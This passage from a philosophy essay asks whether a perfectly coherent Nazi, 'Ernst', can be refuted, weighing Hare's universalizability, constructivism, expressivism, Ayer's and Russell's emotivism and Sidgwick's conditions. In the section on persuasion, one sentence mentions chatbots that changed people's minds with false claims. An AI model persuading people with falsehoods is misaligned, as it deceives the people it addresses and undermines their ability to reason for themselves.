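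But it gives the wrong kind of reason for condemning Ernst. Germany had about 500,000 Jews in 1933, and about 130 times as many other people. If all the others had wanted the Jews dead, on Hare's theory killing them would have been wrong only if the average Jew's desire to live was more than about 130 times as strong as the average non-Jewish German's desire to be rid of them. It probably was, but few people think the wrongness of genocide depends on this ratio. Hare could disregard preferences about other people's lives, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such restrictions are awkward for someone who hopes to derive his ethics from the logic of moral words.

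Ernst can also object to the claim that he must adopt the victims' preferences. Coetzee (1992), in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*, explains that Hare treated it as a conceptual truth that fully knowing another person's preferences involves having the same ones. Coetzee replies that one cannot coherently identify the person in the reversed role as oneself, so the preferences Hare wants us to adopt are not properly our own. Ernst may know exactly how much a Jewish prisoner wants to live and still not want the prisoner to live, even for the case in which he is that prisoner. If Hare insists that the meaning of "I" or "ought" rules this out, he seems to be using the kind of verbal legislation he complained of in 1963.

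Some philosophers still think the project can succeed. Elstein's *Prescriptions and Universalizability* defends Hare's theory in its most ambitious form. Hare himself was not always confident. In his autobiography he described a dream in which he stood on a misty mountain top, delighted to have found a way to answer moral questions rationally. When the mist cleared, he saw around him the graves of philosophers who had thought the same.

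### Caligula and the man who ignored Tuesdays

Gibbard generalized the fanatic's case by imagining an ideally coherent Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. Unlike Ernst, Caligula doesn't have to claim that anyone else should share his ideal. He knows the facts, chooses effective means and never acts against his plans, so a critic can't show him that he fails by any standard he accepts.

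The American philosopher Sharon Street has argued that such ideally coherent eccentrics are possible. One example is Parfit's man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except pain that will come on a Tuesday. On Monday, he will happily choose agony on Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational, although the man has made no mistake about facts or logic.

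This man is surprisingly hard to describe in full. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses Street's suggestion that his preferences might change at midnight, so that on Tuesday morning he bitterly regrets what he arranged on Monday. His earlier selves would then be deliberately making his Tuesday self suffer, which is hardly coherent. If instead he doesn't mind the pain even while it is happening, it's doubtful that he is in agony, and his indifference no longer seems so odd. Examples like Caligula and Ernst need the same scrutiny, because a character who is coherent in a one-sentence description may not be coherent in a fuller one. But it would be rash to assume that every such character would turn out to be incoherent.

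### Is Ernst mistaken?

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with someone like Ernst if he is coherent.

| | Is he mistaken? | Does he have a reason to change? | May others condemn and stop him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realist | Yes, about a moral fact | Yes, whatever he wants | Yes |
| Constructivist of Street's kind | Not by any standard he accepts | No | Yes, for their own reasons |
| Expressivist | Yes, as judged from one's own moral outlook | Yes, as judged from the same outlook | Yes |

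A realist thinks that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone feels or decides. On this view, Ernst is as wrong about murder as someone who thinks the Moon is larger than the Earth. Realism fits how most people think about genocide, but it doesn't provide another test. Ernst may be a realist too, and say that *we* are blind to a fact. Pigden remarks in *Two Arguments for Emotivism and a Methodological Moral* that everyone who believes in absolute goodness has to say that those who disagree with them approve of something bad or disapprove of something good.

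Street, a Humean constructivist, holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from his own values, so a perfectly coherent Caligula has no reason to stop torturing people. His victims still have excellent reasons to lock him up, which follow from their values. Kantian constructivists hope to show that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing other people. If they are right, Caligula is not coherent after all, but a critic would have to show him where his reasoning goes wrong.

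An expressivist expresses an attitude in condemning Ernst. Blanshard thought this view made evil depend on whether someone happens to notice it. He imagined a ship that strikes a whale during the night. In the morning, a passenger sees the body and says the animal's suffering was a very bad thing. If "bad" expresses only the passenger's present feeling, Blanshard argued, nothing was bad about the suffering until somebody came on deck. Similarly, if Ernst killed everyone in a remote village and nobody ever found out, it seems emotivists would have to say that nothing bad had happened.

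Emotivists can reply that the passenger disapproves of the suffering itself, which took place at night. When he is asked whether it would have been bad if nobody had seen the whale, he considers that situation, disapproves of the suffering in it, and says yes. Similarly, one can condemn murders that nobody will ever discover, and say they would be wrong even if Ernst had brought us all up to approve of them. This is a good reply to the whale example, though Blanshard would still complain that the emotivist has told us about his own disapproval and not about the suffering.

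An expressivist has more trouble explaining how Ernst could be mistaken rather than just different from us. Gibbard compares moral judgements with plans, and a person's plans may suit his preferences perfectly even when those preferences are appalling. Daskal (2009) objected in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* that Gibbard can't make sense of errors that come from such defective preferences, and Kurth replied in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*. An expressivist can call Ernst mistaken, but critics will ask whether this means anything more than that the expressivist rejects Ernst's plans.

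### Convincing Ernst and being right to reject his view

We may be justified in rejecting Ernst's view even if we can't prove him wrong. People who deny this confuse three different achievements: convincing him, showing that his position has a defect, and being justified in rejecting it ourselves.

Persuading someone is different from finding a defect in his view. The chatbots changed people's minds with false claims, without finding any defect in what those people believed. And a Nazi who believes in the *Protocols* has bad reasons for his view even if nobody ever persuades him otherwise.

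Sprigge (1988), in *The Rational Foundations of Ethics*, distinguishes three questions: whether moral judgements are objectively true or false, whether there is a rational method for deciding which to accept, and whether people who use such a method well will eventually agree. He allows that a method may be rational even if it isn't especially likely to produce agreement. Two careful people could apply the five tests to their own views all their lives and still disagree.

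The tests would reveal a defect in the views of most real Nazis and might convince some of them, but they do neither in Ernst's case. One can still be justified in rejecting his view by a simple, valid argument: nobody ought to kill people for being Jewish, Ernst's ideal requires it, and so his ideal is wrong. Ernst denies the first premise, but we can usually be justified in believing a premise that an opponent rejects. Russell pointed out that the world could have come into existence five minutes ago, with people who "remember" an unreal past. Someone who consistently believes this can't be refuted from premises he accepts, but hardly anyone concludes that we aren't justified in believing that the world existed last week.

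The comparison isn't perfect, because almost everybody believes in the past, whereas people have often disagreed about whom it is permissible to kill. Ernst can also give an equally valid argument for his view. If coherence is enough to justify a moral view, he is justified in holding his. That result would be uncomfortable, but it wouldn't oblige anyone else to agree with him. A juror who has heard misleading evidence may be justified in thinking that an innocent man is guilty, but the man's wife, who was with him at the time of the crime, is still right to reject the verdict.

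One could instead say that coherence is not enough, and that a moral outlook also needs some decent starting points, such as the belief that other people's suffering matters. Most of us think something like this, and it can explain what is wrong with Ernst's outlook. But it is itself a moral judgement that Ernst will reject, so it doesn't give anyone a new way to argue with him.

The tests do help with the third achievement when people apply them to their own views. If a woman found that her horror of genocide depended on a false belief, or that she would approve of genocide if the victims were foreigners, she would have reason to doubt that her horror was a good guide. If she looks for such faults and finds none, she has removed some possible reasons for doubt, but she has not proved that she is right, since Ernst could report the same result.

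### Is one moral judgement as good as another?

Ayer's critics thought his theory prevented him from calling Ernst's view worse than anyone else's. Blanshard recalled that the 1936 version caused a minor storm among moralists, who took it to imply that nothing was really better than anything else. Ayer rejected this in *Philosophical Essays*. The Spectator's *Mr. Ayer Thinks Again* (1954) reports that he insisted that calling moral judgements emotive does not imply that one is as good as another. He said that the worth of a moral judgement is itself a moral question, whereas his theory was about what kind of thing moral judgements are. He thought that all such theories were neutral about conduct, and so that people who looked to moral philosophers for guidance would be disappointed.

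Whether he was right depends on what "as good as another" means. If it means that we should respect Ernst's judgement as much as anyone's, it is a moral claim, and Ayer was free to deny it. If it means that neither Ernst's judgement nor ours is true, Ayer's theory does imply it. The critics may also have meant that reason supports both equally. Ayer couldn't easily deny this, because he thought argument about values ended once people agreed about facts and logic, and Ernst makes no mistake about either.

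Ayer claimed that his opponents could achieve no more. According to *Subjectivism and Toleration*, he held that someone who calls a judgement objectively true merely says the same thing as the subjectivist "in a louder voice". This is fair as a point about persuasion. If Ernst doesn't care that genocide is wrong, he is unlikely to start caring when he hears that it is *objectively* wrong. But a realist who tells him this also means that he would still be wrong if he won the war and everyone, including her, came to agree with him. An emotivist can use the same words to express his present opposition to that future, but he can't say, as she can, that everyone in it would have overlooked a fact.

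Dworkin argued in 1996 that moral scepticism is itself a moral position. Suppose a sceptic says that nothing is really wrong. It seems to follow that genocide isn't wrong, and so that it is permissible, which is what Ernst says. If this is correct, nobody can stand outside morality and say that nothing is wrong without agreeing with Ernst.

A sceptic can resist the last step. Someone who denies that a house is cursed because he thinks there are no curses isn't saying that it is blessed. Likewise, a sceptic may say that acts are neither wrong nor permissible, because he thinks all moral talk is mistaken. If "permissible" just means "not wrong", he has to call genocide permissible, but he can add that he isn't recommending or licensing it, and that he will fight Ernst anyway. So Dworkin's conclusion is plausible for sceptics who conclude that people may do as they like, but less so for those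 who draw no practical conclusion.

### Russell's unease

Russell accepted a theory much like Ayer's but was less comfortable with it. Pigden explains that Russell first followed Moore in believing that good and evil were objective, but gave this up after reading the philosopher George Santayana. Russell wrote that he had never managed to be "as bland and comfortable about it" as Santayana. In his later version of the theory, calling something good expresses the wish that everyone should desire it. *Subjectivism and Toleration* reports that Russell was bothered by the feeling that he had no right to hold his ethical beliefs so passionately if they were not objective.

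It isn't clear why he thought this. People love their children passionately without thinking them objectively more lovable than other children. But moral convictions, unlike love, lead people to make demands on others. If Russell asks a soldier to risk his life to stop Ernst, the soldier may want a better reason than Russell's wish that everyone wanted Ernst stopped. Russell could reply by describing what Ernst will do to the people in the next town. He would give those facts as his reason for opposing Ernst on any theory, and the soldier probably cares about them already.

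Russell's unease makes sense for anyone who thinks of moral conviction as a kind of knowledge. A man who would bet everything on a horse because he believes he has foreseen the result should stop when he learns that he has foreseen nothing. Someone whose moral outlook depends on the belief that he perceives moral facts may likewise lose some confidence if he becomes an emotivist. Someone who never thought of his convictions that way has no such reason to lose confidence.

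Russell also hoped that subjectivism would reduce "cruelty, persecution, punishment, and moral reprobation", because he thought that people would be gentler if they recognised that ethics was subjective. Pigden reports that the Bolsheviks, who in theory accepted something close to subjectivism, disappointed Russell when he visited Russia. Ayer's neutrality claim explains why the hope was misplaced. Toleration is a moral ideal, so a theory about moral language that implies nothing about how to behave can't imply that people should be tolerant. Ernst could accept all of Russell's theory and still wish that everyone desired a world without Jews.

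### Sidgwick's stricter standard

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick set four conditions that a proposition must meet before we can regard it as self-evident with the highest degree of certainty. Its terms must be clear and precise. It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, so that we don't mistake a habit or a strong feeling for an insight. It must be consistent with the other propositions we accept as self-evident. And other people must not deny it, unless we have more reason to suspect an error in their minds than in our own.

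Ernst's ideal has trouble meeting the first condition. The Nazis claimed to define Jews by race, but their decree of November 1935 counted anyone with three or four Jewish grandparents as a Jew, and counted a grandparent as Jewish if he or she had belonged to the Jewish religious community. So the grandchildren of converts to Judaism could count as racially Jewish. Ernst can choose a clearer definition, but he will then have to say it is self-evident that everyone who meets it should die, including people no other Nazi would have considered Jewish.

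The second condition might trouble him too if he grew up among people who hated Jews, since he would have to ask whether he was repeating what he heard as a child. But his opponents also learned much of their morality as children, so they have to ask the same question. He can satisfy the third condition if he doesn't claim that anything else is self-evident.

The fourth condition is the most demanding. Ernst fails it because nearly everyone rejects his principle, and he can't explain their rejection by pointing to errors of fact. But Ernst also rejects ours, and if one coherent opponent were enough to make a principle uncertain, no moral principle would be certain.

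But Ernst is imaginary, and Sidgwick was concerned with disagreement between real people. One can imagine a stubborn opponent of any belief, even that two and two make four. Real defenders of genocide have usually believed absurd things about their victims or would not have accepted the same treatment themselves. These errors, which the five tests can reveal, give us the independent reason Sidgwick required to suspect their judgment. Without them, our only reason to discount a Nazi's opinion would be that he disagreed with us, and he would have the same reason to discount ours.

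Sidgwick's condition would be harder to accept if the disagreement were real and the tests revealed no error. Suppose half of humanity shared Ernst's view and were, like him, well informed, consistent, and willing to die by their own rule. Sidgwick thought that when we have no more reason to suspect an error in the other person than in ourselves, comparing the two judgements must leave us neutral, at least for a time. We would then have to be neutral about whether to kill the Jews. Most people would sooner conclude that something is wrong with Sidgwick's condition.
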